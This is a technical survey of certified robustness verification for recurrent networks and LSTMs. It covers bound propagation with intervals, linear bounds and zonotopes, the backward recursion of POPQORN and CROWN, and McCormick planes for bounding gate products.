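# Bound propagation for recurrent networks and what transformer verification took from it

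## Recurrent networks and the guarantees sought for them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, a sound recording or a video, one element at a time. After each element it updates its hidden state, a vector of numbers that summarises the sequence so far. As with other neural networks, an adversary can often change its output by making a change to the input that is too slight to matter to a person. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Testing a network against known attacks shows at most that those attacks fail. Verification aims to prove that no change within a stated limit alters the prediction.

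The first verifiers covered feed-forward networks, in which data passes once through a fixed stack of layers. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups extended verification to recurrent networks, mainly the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose gates multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention, the central operation in the transformers behind current language models, also multiplies such quantities. This shared difficulty is the main reason to ask whether the recurrent work was a precursor of transformer verification.

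### The networks

Write $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ for the input sequence. Each $x^{(t)}$ is a frame: a word's vector, a slice of audio, a strip of an image. A time step is one application of the recurrent cell to one frame. In the simplest design, the vanilla recurrent network, a time step computes

$$h^{(t)} = \tanh\left(W_h h^{(t-1)} + W_x x^{(t)} + b\right)$$

from the previous hidden state and the current frame. The starting state $h^{(0)}$ is usually zero. After the last step a linear layer turns the hidden state into one score per class, $F(X) = W_F h^{(m)} + b_F$, and the highest score is the prediction.

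The LSTM has a second vector, the cell state $c^{(t)}$, and four intermediate vectors that control what enters and leaves it. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, a paper on certified bounds for recurrent classifiers, use the standard equations, which in the notation above are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i^{(t)} &= \sigma\left(W_{ix} x^{(t)} + W_{ih} h^{(t-1)} + b_i\right) && \text{(input gate)}\\
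f^{(t)} &= \sigma\left(W_{fx} x^{(t)} + W_{fh} h^{(t-1)} + b_f\right) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
g^{(t)} &= \tanh\left(W_{gx} x^{(t)} + W_{gh} h^{(t-1)} + b_g\right) && \text{(candidate)}\\
o^{(t)} &= \sigma\left(W_{ox} x^{(t)} + W_{oh} h^{(t-1)} + b_o\right) && \text{(output gate)}\\
c^{(t)} &= f^{(t)} \odot c^{(t-1)} + i^{(t)} \odot g^{(t)} && \text{(cell state)}\\
h^{(t)} &= o^{(t)} \odot \tanh\left(c^{(t)}\right) && \text{(hidden state)}
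\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Each gate therefore controls how much of another quantity passes through. For example, the old cell state is almost entirely kept where the forget gate is near 1 and almost entirely lost where it is near 0. The last two equations contain three gate products, in which a gate's sigmoid output multiplies another varying quantity. A cell with 32 hidden units therefore performs 96 of these scalar multiplications at every time step.

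The arguments of the sigmoid and tanh functions are the pre-activations. Written in terms of these, the three products take only two forms, $\sigma(v)\,z$ for the forget gate and the old cell state, and $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ for the other two. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell state. It uses a reset gate and an update gate that mixes the old hidden state with a new candidate. It also contains gate products, and Ko and colleagues use a similar derivation for it.

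Unrolling removes the loop. For a vanilla network and two frames, substituting the first time step into the second gives

$$h^{(2)} = \tanh\left(W_h \tanh\left(W_h h^{(0)} + W_x x^{(1)} + b\right) + W_x x^{(2)} + b\right),$$

which is a feed-forward network with two hidden layers. Two things set it apart from an ordinary one. Both layers use the same weights, and the second frame enters halfway up instead of at the bottom. With $m$ frames the unrolled network is $m$ layers deep and frame $t$ enters at depth $t$, so the first frame influences the output through $m$ copies of the cell and the last frame through a single copy. An LSTM unrolls in the same way, with a whole cell in place of each layer and two vectors passing between neighbours.

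Sharing weights across time steps saves a verifier little work. The tightness of the bounds on a nonlinear function depends on the range of its input, which differs between time steps, so the verifier must compute new bounds at each step. A proof for the unrolled network also holds only for the sequence length used in unrolling.

### The verification question

Suppose a classifier assigns the correct class $j$ to an input $X_0$, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of inputs that an adversary could put in its place. The classifier is robust at $X_0$ if

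$$F_j(X) > F_i(X) \quad \text{for every } i \neq j \text{ and every } X \in \mathcal{S}.$$

Verification questions still take the same form. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as proving that an output condition holds for all inputs that meet an input condition. Ko and colleagues limited themselves to classifiers because it is less clear what counts as a mistake in tasks such as translation.

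The guarantee then depends on the choice of $\mathcal{S}$. Work on recurrent networks used three kinds of set, two of them based on the norm ball, the set of all points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a centre. The maximum norm lets each coordinate move independently by up to $\varepsilon$, while the Euclidean norm limits the length of the whole displacement to $\varepsilon$. Ko and colleagues allow any $\ell_p$ norm with $p \geq 1$, which includes both. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the verifier Prover, uses the maximum norm. In its speech experiments, the coordinates are samples of the sound wave, and the size of the perturbation is given in decibels relative to the signal.

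A single-frame adversary may perturb any one frame within its ball while the others stay fixed. A stronger adversary may perturb every frame at once, each within its own ball. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, define both sets of perturbations and prove that robustness against the stronger adversary implies robustness against the weaker, since every single-frame perturbation is also a case of the all-frame one. The converse fails because two changes that are harmless separately may flip the prediction together. Bounds for the stronger guarantee are less precise because the inputs to the nonlinear functions range more widely when every frame varies, and a straight line approximates a curve less closely over a wider range.

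Zhang and colleagues also claim that earlier certified defences for recurrent networks dealt only with single frames, but *POPQORN* places a ball around every frame in its derivation and notes that the same method also applies when only some frames are distorted.

Norm balls suit sound and images, where any small change to the numbers gives another possible input, but most points near a word's vector do not represent any word. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a word substitution set $S(x,i)$ for each position $i$ of a text $x$. The set holds the original word and similar ones, so "films" might become "movies" and "made" might become "delivered". The adversary may substitute words at every position at once, so the number of possible texts is the product of the set sizes. For the IMDB film reviews, the median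 number is $10^{31}$ and the maximum is $10^{271}$, too many to check one by one.

Jia and colleagues make the problem continuous again by drawing a box around the word vectors. At each position, they record the smallest and largest value of each vector coordinate among the words on the list. The box contains every permitted word, along with many points that correspond to no word, so a proof for the box covers all the substitutions. A certified ball around the word's vector would give the same assurance only if it contained every replacement, and a small ball may not contain even the nearest synonym.

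### Soundness, incompleteness and the certified radius

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that finding the smallest adversarial perturbation in a norm ball is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Exact verifiers exist, but Du, Ji and colleagues, who published the recurrent verifier *Cert-RNN* in 2021, consider them difficult to scale even to medium-sized networks. All the recurrent methods discussed here instead compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable output and is easier to describe than the exact set.

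If the correct class has the highest score throughout the larger set of outputs, it also does throughout the true set, which the larger one contains. A method with this property is sound, meaning that it never certifies a network as robust when an allowed perturbation can cause a misclassification. It is incomplete because the larger set may contain wrong outputs that no allowed input produces, so a proof can fail even when no adversarial example exists.

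Ryou and colleagues give a small example of this. They take one LSTM cell with two output units and a single input between $-1.2$ and $1.2$, and ask whether the second output always exceeds the first. Their initial bounds, which are the tightest of their kind for each operation taken alone, show only that the second output minus the first is at least $-0.11$, which is too weak to prove the property. The property does hold, since evaluating the cell's equations directly gives a smallest difference of about $0.10$, at an input of $1.2$. Ryou and colleagues then prove it by taking the final comparison into account when they choose their bounds.

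With norm balls one can also ask how far the guarantee reaches. Let $\gamma_j^L(\varepsilon)$ be a proven lower bound on the correct class's score when the balls have radius $\varepsilon$, and $\gamma_i^U(\varepsilon)$ a proven upper bound on the score of class $i$. Ko and colleagues look for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which

$$\gamma_j^L(\varepsilon) \geq \gamma_i^U(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for all } i \neq j,$$

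apart from the possibility of an exact tie. This largest value is the certified radius. No formula yields it, because the bounds themselves depend on $\varepsilon$ in a complicated way: a larger ball widens the range of every pre-activation, and that changes every enclosure downstream. So they search. They start from some radius, compute all the bounds, increase the radius if the condition holds and decrease it if it does not, and repeat until the value settles or the iterations run out. Every trial costs a full bound computation through all time steps. A trial that succeeds is already a proof for its own radius, so stopping early gives a smaller certified radius but never a false one.

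The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. A wide gap between them can mean that the verifier's bounds are loose or that the attack is weak, and one cannot tell which from the two numbers alone.

### Intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes

The methods differ mainly in the shape they use to enclose the possible values of the neurons. To see how the shapes differ, suppose an input $x$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$ and feeds two neurons, $u = x$ and $v = \tanh(x)$, and a later neuron computes $u - v$. Because $u$ and $v$ rise and fall together, the true range of the difference is only $-0.238$ to $0.238$.

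Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. For a layer $Wx + b$ with inputs between the vectors $l$ and $u$, the lower bound of the output is $W^+ l + W^- u + b$, where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones; exchanging $l$ and $u$ gives the upper bound. For an increasing function such as tanh, the output bounds are its values at the two input bounds. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, which is why Jia and colleagues could use intervals inside a training loop. In the example, $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and $\tanh(x)$ between $-0.762$ and $0.762$, so intervals bound the difference between $-1.762$ and $1.762$, more than seven times as wide as the true range. The upper end would require $x$ to be $1$ for one neuron and $-1$ for the other, but intervals do not record that both neurons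 depend on the same input.

Linear bound propagation encloses the output between two linear functions of the input. A verifier usually starts at the output and replaces each neuron by a linear bound in terms of earlier neurons until only the input remains. In the example, $\tanh(x)$ lies between the parallel lines $0.762x - 0.082$ and $0.762x + 0.082$. Substituting the lower line gives $u - v \leq 0.238x + 0.082$, which is at most $0.320$, and by symmetry the difference is at least $-0.320$. Most of the shared dependence on $x$ has cancelled. Boetius and colleagues note that the method is exact on compositions of linear functions, so any looseness comes from the nonlinear ones. Converting the final linear function to a number is also exact. Over an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$, the largest value of $w \cdot x$ is $w \cdot x_0 + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_q$ with $1/p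 + 1/q = 1$. For the maximum norm, $\lVert w \rVert_q$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

A zonotope describes the neurons' values jointly, as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared error terms:

$$z = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i e_i, \qquad -1 \leq e_i \leq 1.$$

Here $\alpha_0$ and the $\alpha_i$ are vectors with one entry per neuron. Two neurons with non-zero entries for the same $e_i$ vary together, and the bounds for a single neuron are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the $\alpha_i$. Linear layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly. A nonlinear function adds a new error term for each neuron to cover the gap between curve and line. In the example, $x = e_1$ and $\tanh(x)$ becomes $0.762e_1 + 0.082e_2$, so the difference is $0.238e_1 - 0.082e_2$ and again lies between $-0.320$ and $0.320$. This matches the linear bounds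 because both calculations use the same two lines for tanh. In general the two methods use different lines, so their results need not match. *Cert-RNN* uses zonotopes because they preserve these correlations, though they require more computation than boxes because the list of error terms grows with every time step.

Correlation can be lost again at the end of a computation. Ko and colleagues compare a lower bound on one score with a separate upper bound on another, although the same perturbation may push both scores in the same direction. Ryou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues bound the difference of the two scores directly, so whatever the scores have in common can cancel. Even with identical enclosures before the last layer, bounding the difference can certify inputs that comparing separate bounds cannot.

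### Obstacles in 2019

Ko and colleagues compared eight earlier approaches to measuring robustness, including CROWN, a linear bound propagation method from 2018, and found that none handled recurrent structures. They gave three reasons why extending verification to recurrent networks was difficult. First, the gates of an LSTM or GRU are coupled, so the hidden state depends on products of several nonlinear functions. Second, a recurrent network receives a new frame at every time step, whereas earlier verifiers assumed that the whole input entered at the bottom of the network. Third, the least noticeable attack on text is often the one that changes the fewest words, so a useful measure has to quantify how hard it is for an attack to succeed by changing a single frame.

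A verifier can handle the second and third obstacles on this list by tracking each frame's contribution. A linear bound on the output of an unrolled network is a sum with one term per frame, so the verifier can collect the terms as it passes the time steps, and a frame that the adversary cannot change contributes a constant. Coupled gates are harder because a gate product is a surface over two variables and needs a plane above it and a plane below, while a sigmoid or tanh curve fits between two lines. According to Ryou and colleagues, these surfaces are neither convex nor concave, and the best planes have no closed-form solution.

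## Carrying linear bounds backwards through time

A vanilla recurrent network contains no gate products, so bounding lines are enough to verify it. Ko and colleagues derive the method for two time steps and then extend it to any number. The derivation starts from a class score and works back towards the first frame, replacing each tanh with a bounding line.

### The recursion for a vanilla network

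Write $y^{(t)} = W_h h^{(t-1)} + W_x x^{(t)} + b$ for the pre-activations at time step $t$, so that $h^{(t)} = \tanh(y^{(t)})$. Suppose for now that the verifier already has a range $l_r^{(t)} \leq y_r^{(t)} \leq u_r^{(t)}$ for every hidden unit $r$ at every step. On each range it encloses the curve between two lines,

$$\alpha_L\, y + \beta_L \;\leq\; \tanh(y) \;\leq\; \alpha_U\, y + \beta_U,$$

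with separate slopes and offsets for each unit and each step.

To bound the score of class $j$ from above, the verifier starts with $F_j(X) = \lambda^{(m)} h^{(m)} + b_{F,j}$, where the row vector $\lambda^{(m)}$ is row $j$ of $W_F$. Unit $r$ contributes $\lambda_r \tanh(y_r)$ to this sum. If $\lambda_r$ is positive, putting the upper line in place of tanh can only raise the sum. If $\lambda_r$ is negative, the upper line would lower it, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality, so the verifier uses the lower line instead. The sign of the coefficient therefore settles the choice of line:

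$$(\alpha_r, \beta_r) = \begin{cases} (\alpha_{U,r},\, \beta_{U,r}) & \text{if } \lambda_r \geq 0,\\ (\alpha_{L,r},\, \beta_{L,r}) & \text{if } \lambda_r < 0. \end{cases}$$

The bound is now linear in $y^{(m)}$, and $y^{(m)}$ is linear in the previous hidden state and the current frame. Substituting its definition gives an expression of the same form as the starting one, but in terms of $h^{(m-1)}$. The verifier can therefore repeat the same two updates for $t = m, m-1, \dots, 1$:

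$$
\begin{aligned}
\mu^{(t)} &= \lambda^{(t)} \odot \alpha^{(t)} && \text{(coefficients of } y^{(t)}\text{)}\\
\lambda^{(t-1)} &= \mu^{(t)} W_h && \text{(coefficients of } h^{(t-1)}\text{)}
\end{aligned}
$$

At each step it also sets aside a term $\mu^{(t)} W_x x^{(t)}$ for the frame and a constant $\mu^{(t)} b + \lambda^{(t)} \beta^{(t)}$. At the first time step only frames, constants and the fixed starting state remain:

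$$F_j(X) \;\leq\; \lambda^{(0)} h^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \mu^{(t)} W_x x^{(t)} + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left(\mu^{(t)} b + \lambda^{(t)} \beta^{(t)}\right) + b_{F,j}.$$

Substituting a definition leaves the right-hand side unchanged, and substituting a linear bound never lowers it, so the inequality holds for all allowed inputs.

Hölder's inequality, which underlies the earlier formula for the largest value of a linear function over a norm ball, turns this bound into a number. Moving frame $t$ away from its original value $x_0^{(t)}$ can raise its term by at most $\varepsilon \lVert \mu^{(t)} W_x \rVert_q$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$ as before, so the final bound is

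$$\gamma_j^U = \lambda^{(0)} h^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left( \mu^{(t)} W_x x_0^{(t)} + \varepsilon \left\lVert \mu^{(t)} W_x \right\rVert_q + \mu^{(t)} b + \lambda^{(t)} \beta^{(t)} \right) + b_{F,j}.$$

For the lower bound $\gamma_j^L$, the verifier swaps the two lines in the sign rule and subtracts the norm terms. Each frame can also have its own radius $\varepsilon_t$ in place of $\varepsilon$. If the adversary can change only frame $t$, every earlier hidden state is known, so the recursion can stop at $h^{(t-1)}$.

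The upper and lower lines for each unit are fixed by the ranges, and the backward pass chooses between them using the sign of the unit's coefficient, which depends on the output being bounded. It may use a unit's upper line for one class score and its lower line for another. The signs can also change from one time step to the next because $W_h$ mixes the coefficients. Each score therefore needs its own backward pass, and in general its upper and lower bounds need separate passes too.

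### A two-step example

Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes $h_1 = \tanh(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \tanh(h_1 + x_2)$, where both inputs lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. We want an upper bound on the output, $h_2 - h_1$.

Interval bounds put $h_1$ within $\pm 0.0997$ and the second pre-activation, $h_1 + x_2$, within $\pm 0.1997$. So $h_2$ is at most $\tanh(0.1997) = 0.1971$, and the bound on the difference is $0.1971 + 0.0997 = 0.297$. As in the earlier single-input example, reaching this total requires $h_1$ to be at its maximum in one term and its minimum in the other.

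The linear calculation starts with the chord, the straight line through the two end points of the curve. Over $\pm 0.1997$ its slope is $0.1971 / 0.1997 = 0.9869$, and parallel lines with offsets of $\pm 0.0010$ enclose the curve. The coefficient of $h_2$ is $+1$, so the upper line applies:

$$h_2 - h_1 \;\leq\; 0.9869\,(h_1 + x_2) + 0.0010 - h_1 \;=\; -0.0131\,h_1 + 0.9869\,x_2 + 0.0010.$$

The two occurrences of $h_1$ have nearly cancelled before the verifier bounds $h_1$ at all. What remains has a negative coefficient, so the next substitution uses the lower line for $h_1$, which is $0.9967x_1 - 0.0001$ over the range $\pm 0.1$:

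$$h_2 - h_1 \;\leq\; -0.0130\,x_1 + 0.9869\,x_2 + 0.0010.$$

By Hölder's inequality the right-hand side is at most $0.1 \times (0.0130 + 0.9869) + 0.0010 = 0.101$.

The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so $\tanh(h_1 + x_2) - h_1$ never increases with $h_1$, and it always increases with $x_2$. Its true maximum is therefore at $x_1 = -0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, where the difference is $\tanh(0.1 - 0.0997) + 0.0997 = 0.100$. The linear bound reaches its maximum at the same inputs and exceeds the true value by about one per cent.

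The advantage shrinks when the inputs range more widely. Repeating the calculation with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$ gives:

| Input range | True maximum | Linear bounds, chord slope | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm 0.1$ | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.297 |
| $\pm 1$ | 0.996 | 1.163 | 1.704 |

The linear bound is now about 17 per cent too high, almost entirely because of the offsets of the lines. For narrow ranges centred on zero, the offset grows roughly with the cube of the range's width. In the first calculation, the range is twice as wide at the second time step as at the first, and the offset is about eight times as large.

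### Choosing the lines

Any valid pair of lines keeps the recursion sound, but closer lines give a tighter result. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the feed-forward method from which POPQORN takes its recursion. CROWN's rules for choosing the lines cover both tanh and sigmoid, since both functions are convex below zero and concave above it.

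If the whole range lies above zero, the chord lies below the curve and serves as the lower line, while the tangent at any point in the range lies above the curve and can serve as the upper line. If the whole range lies below zero, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.

A range that spans zero needs a mixture of the two. The upper line starts at the left end point of the curve and touches the curve at some point $d \geq 0$. It acts as a chord over the convex part and as a tangent over the concave part, so it stays above the curve throughout. The touching point satisfies

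$$\frac{\sigma(d) - \sigma(l)}{d - l} = \sigma'(d),$$

where $\sigma$ stands for either function and $l$ is the lower end of the range. This equation has no closed-form solution, so the verifier finds $d$ by binary search. If $d$ falls beyond the upper end of the range, the chord already lies above the curve and takes the tangent's place. The lower line is the mirror image, running from the right end point to a touching point at or below zero.

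Unlike the parallel pair in the worked example, these lines have different slopes, so each can fit its own side of the curve more closely. Using them in that example gives $h_2$ an upper line with a slope of $0.990$ and an offset of $0.0007$, and lowers the final bound from $0.1010$ to $0.1006$.

### The descent from CROWN

CROWN generalised an earlier method, Fast-Lin, which *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) presented for networks with ReLU activations. Fast-Lin requires the upper and lower lines of a neuron to have the same slope, so the upper and lower bounds have identical input coefficients and differ only in their constants. CROWN drops this restriction and accepts any activation function that a verifier can enclose between two lines. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that CROWN's certified radii on large ReLU networks are 19 to 26 per cent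 larger than Fast-Lin's but take roughly twice as long to compute. They mention recurrent networks and LSTMs as applications that need activations other than ReLU.

POPQORN came a year after CROWN, and Tsui-Wei Weng and Luca Daniel worked on both. The two derivations correspond closely and share most of their symbols. Both replace each activation with its upper or lower bounding line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, then fold the slopes into new equivalent weights and repeat until they reach the input.

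CROWN bounds a network with one input vector, so its final formula has a single norm term, $\varepsilon \lVert \Lambda^{(0)} \rVert_q$, where $\Lambda^{(0)}$ holds that vector's coefficients. A vanilla recurrent network receives an input at every frame, so POPQORN's formula has one norm term per frame. Extending CROWN to these networks therefore mostly means tracking separate coefficients for each frame's input.

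The recursion can also bound the difference between two scores directly if it starts from the difference between their rows in the last weight matrix. Zhang, Weng and colleagues mention this in a footnote and note that Fast-Lin used it too. In the recurrent case, the verifier sets $\lambda^{(m)}$ to row $i$ of $W_F$ minus row $j$.

### Ranges first

The backward recursion cannot begin until the verifier has a range for every pre-activation, because the ranges determine the lines that bound each activation. Each range must contain every value its pre-activation can take. A line that lies above tanh on one range may cross it outside that range, so a verifier that uses too narrow a range could certify a network that an adversary can fool.

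The verifier computes the ranges forwards, one time step at a time. $y^{(1)}$ is a linear function of the first frame alone, so Hölder's inequality gives its exact range, which the verifier uses to draw the lines for the first step. It then treats each entry of $y^{(2)}$ as the output of a shorter network, and a backward pass through one tanh layer gives the range for the second step. Finding the ranges for $y^{(3)}$ takes a backward pass through two layers, and so on up to the last time step. The verifier can bound the class scores only after it has the ranges for every step.

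Simple intervals would also give valid ranges with much less computation, but these usually become wider. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021), which compares the two approaches for feed-forward networks, describes linear bounds as typically tighter than interval bounds. For a single neuron, however, a linear bound can be slightly looser. In the worked example, the upper chord line for $h_1$ reaches $0.0998$ at the end of the range, while the interval bound is $0.0997$, the value of tanh there. Since both ranges are valid, a verifier can compute both and keep the narrower one, as the worked example does for the second pre-activation.

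The number of operations needed to compute all the ranges grows faster than the length of the sequence. To compute the ranges at step $t$ with $s$ hidden units, the verifier carries an $s \times s$ matrix of coefficients back through $t - 1$ earlier steps, using about $s^3$ operations for each. Over $m$ time steps, it does this $m(m-1)/2$ times, which is 6 for 4 frames and 91 for 14 frames. The total is $O(m^2 s^3)$, the same order that Zhang, Weng and colleagues derive for a feed-forward network with $m$ layers of $s$ neurons. The search for the certified radius repeats the whole computation at every trial radius.

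Matrix products are fast to compute by the standards of verification. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reports a speed-up of two orders of magnitude or more over methods based on linear programming, and CROWN handles a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. LSTMs take far longer to verify. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about 4 hours to certify 1,000 samples for LSTMs with 4 frames and about a day for those with 14. Their remaining experiments took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor.

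The sixfold increase from 4 to 14 frames is larger than the 3.5-fold growth in length but smaller than the fifteenfold growth in backward matrix operations. It could be smaller because the verifier does some of its work only once per time step. An LSTM requires a good deal of such work, since the verifier must find new bounding planes for the gate products at every step.

### Where an LSTM needs planes

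In an LSTM, the first step of the recursion is already difficult, because the score depends on the last hidden state and each entry of that state is a product of two factors that both vary with the input. The product is $\sigma(y^o)\tanh(c)$, where $y^o$ is the pre-activation of the output gate and $c$ is the cell state.

Bounding each factor separately by linear functions is not enough, because the product of two linear functions is quadratic. The same difficulty arises in CROWN's optional extension to quadratic bounds on activation functions, where the output bound after one layer is a quadratic function of the previous layer's values. For a two-layer network, the verifier can optimise this function directly over the input. For deeper networks, Zhang, Weng and colleagues propose using the previous layer's numerical bounds as constraints, which ends the backward substitution. The recursion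 can continue through an LSTM only if each product has bounds that are linear in both variables together.

Such a bound is a plane. For a gate product with variables $v$ and $z$, Ko and colleagues use an upper and a lower plane of the form

$$\alpha v + \hat{\alpha} z + \beta,$$

valid over the rectangle that the two ranges form. The sign rule carries over, except that the sign now selects two slopes and an offset together.

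Suppose the recursion has reached time step $t$ with coefficients $\lambda$ on the hidden state $h^{(t)}$ and $\kappa$ on the cell state $c^{(t)}$. At the last time step $\kappa$ is zero, because the classifier uses only the hidden state. The verifier first replaces the output product $\sigma(y^o)\tanh(c^{(t)})$ with planes, choosing each by the sign of $\lambda_r$. One part of each coefficient goes to the output gate's pre-activation and another part to the cell state, whose total coefficient becomes

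$$\bar{\kappa} = \kappa + \lambda \odot \hat{\alpha}^{oc}.$$

Here the superscript $oc$ marks the planes for the output gate and the cell state. The cell state is itself a sum of two products, $\sigma(y^f)\,c^{(t-1)}$ and $\sigma(y^i)\tanh(y^g)$, and $\bar{\kappa}$ multiplies both. The verifier replaces these in turn, now choosing the planes by the sign of $\bar{\kappa}_r$. Afterwards the coefficients stand as follows, with $fc$ marking the planes for the forget gate and the old cell state, and $ig$ those for the input gate and the candidate:

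| Quantity | Coefficient in the bound |
|---|---|
| Output gate pre-activation, $y^o$ | $\lambda \odot \alpha^{oc}$ |
| Forget gate pre-activation, $y^f$ | $\bar{\kappa} \odot \alpha^{fc}$ |
| Input gate pre-activation, $y^i$ | $\bar{\kappa} \odot \alpha^{ig}$ |
| Candidate pre-activation, $y^g$ | $\bar{\kappa} \odot \hat{\alpha}^{ig}$ |
| Previous cell state, $c^{(t-1)}$ | $\bar{\kappa} \odot \hat{\alpha}^{fc}$ |

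All four pre-activations are linear in the frame and the previous hidden state, so the verifier can substitute their definitions just as it does in a vanilla network. The new coefficients of $h^{(t-1)}$ are

$$(\lambda \odot \alpha^{oc}) W_{oh} + (\bar{\kappa} \odot \alpha^{fc}) W_{fh} + (\bar{\kappa} \odot \alpha^{ig}) W_{ih} + (\bar{\kappa} \odot \hat{\alpha}^{ig}) W_{gh},$$

and the frame's coefficients are the same sum with the input weights $W_{ox}$, $W_{fx}$, $W_{ix}$ and $W_{gx}$. The verifier sets the frame's term and the constants aside and continues to step $t-1$ with two sets of coefficients, one for the hidden state and one for the cell state. At the start of the sequence it applies Hölder's inequality frame by frame, as before.

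Coefficients therefore travel back through both the hidden state and the cell state. Weight matrices mix the units along the hidden-state route, while each unit's coefficient is multiplied only by $\hat{\alpha}^{fc}$ along the cell-state route. If the forget gate's value were known, its product with the old cell state would be linear in that state, and the slope $\hat{\alpha}^{fc}$ would equal the gate's value. A gate near 1 would then leave the coefficient almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 would nearly remove it.

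The LSTM also needs more ranges, computed in a particular order. At each time step, the verifier first bounds the four pre-activations. These bounds and the range of the old cell state give the rectangles for the forget and input products. The verifier uses the planes on those rectangles to bound the new cell state, and it needs this range before it can construct the planes for the output product. A cell with 32 hidden units has 96 gate products, so each trial radius requires 192 planes per time step.

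Valid planes always exist because, as Ko and colleagues point out, a gate product on a bounded rectangle has a maximum and a minimum, and horizontal planes at these heights enclose it. But horizontal planes have zero slopes, so if the verifier used them for every product, all the coefficients in the table would become zero at the last time step. The bound would then be a constant that does not capture how the gates and the cell state depend on the same frames. The planes have to tilt with the surface to preserve that dependence, and POPQORN finds tilted planes by numerical optimisation.

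## Bounding a gate product one operation at a time

Instead of using numerical optimisation, a verifier can obtain tilted planes by treating a gate product as a short chain of operations. It encloses the sigmoid and the tanh between lines, as in a vanilla network, and then applies a general rule for multiplying two uncertain numbers. Each step needs only a simple formula or a short search, so the calculation is fast, but each step adds error.

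An LSTM cell contains three gate products:

| Gate product | In terms of pre-activations | Operations to enclose |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate times old cell state | $\sigma(y^f)\,c^{(t-1)}$ | sigmoid, multiplication |
| Input gate times candidate | $\sigma(y^i)\tanh(y^g)$ | sigmoid, tanh, multiplication |
| Output gate times tanh of the new cell state | $\sigma(y^o)\tanh(c^{(t)})$ | sigmoid, tanh, multiplication |

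Each hidden unit therefore needs eight enclosures per time step, or 256 for a cell with 32 units.

### The interval rule

Write $a$ for the gate's sigmoid output and $k$ for the quantity it multiplies, which is either the old cell state or a tanh. Suppose the verifier knows that $l_a \leq a \leq u_a$ and $l_k \leq k \leq u_k$. Jia and colleagues bound the product by the smallest and largest of the four corner products:

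$$\min\{l_a l_k,\; l_a u_k,\; u_a l_k,\; u_a u_k\} \;\leq\; ak \;\leq\; \max\{l_a l_k,\; l_a u_k,\; u_a l_k,\; u_a u_k\}.$$

The rule holds because $ak$ is linear in $a$ when $k$ is fixed, so its extremes lie at the ends of the range of $a$. With $a$ fixed at either end, the product is linear in $k$, so its extremes lie at the ends of the range of $k$. The rule takes four multiplications in general, but a sigmoid output is never negative, so two are enough for a gate. For example, the upper bound is $u_a u_k$ if $u_k$ is positive and $l_a u_k$ otherwise.

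When $v$ and $z$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$, $\sigma(v)$ lies between $0.269$ and $0.731$ and $\tanh(z)$ between $-0.762$ and $0.762$, so the product $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ lies between $-0.557$ and $0.557$. These bounds are exact, since the product equals $0.557$ at $v = z = 1$ and $-0.557$ at $v = 1$, $z = -1$.

Intervals give the best possible range for a single product of independent inputs. As usual with intervals, the bounds become loose when a later operation involves the same inputs. Suppose a later layer subtracts $0.5\tanh(z)$ from the product. The true difference is $(\sigma(v) - 0.5)\tanh(z)$, which stays within $\pm 0.176$. Intervals bound it by $0.557 + 0.381 = 0.938$ on either side, which is more than five times too wide. Du and colleagues reject interval multiplication for this reason and look for bounding planes instead.

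### McCormick's inequalities

A standard set of planes for a product comes from global optimisation, where it carries the name of McCormick. The derivation uses only the fact that two non-negative numbers have a non-negative product. Since $a - l_a$ and $k - l_k$ are both non-negative,

$$(a - l_a)(k - l_k) \geq 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad ak \;\geq\; l_a k + l_k a - l_a l_k.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $a$ and $k$, so it is a plane below the surface. Measuring the distances from other ends of the ranges gives three more planes:

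$$
\begin{aligned}
(u_a - a)(u_k - k) \geq 0 \quad&\Longrightarrow\quad ak \;\geq\; u_a k + u_k a - u_a u_k,\\
(u_a - a)(k - l_k) \geq 0 \quad&\Longrightarrow\quad ak \;\leq\; u_a k + l_k a - u_a l_k,\\
(a - l_a)(u_k - k) \geq 0 \quad&\Longrightarrow\quad ak \;\leq\; l_a k + u_k a - l_a u_k.
\end{aligned}
$$

The gap between the surface and each plane is the product on the left of that plane's line. It is zero along two edges of the rectangle and largest at the corner where the other two edges meet. In the example, the lower planes are $0.269k - 0.762a + 0.205$ and $0.731k + 0.762a - 0.557$.

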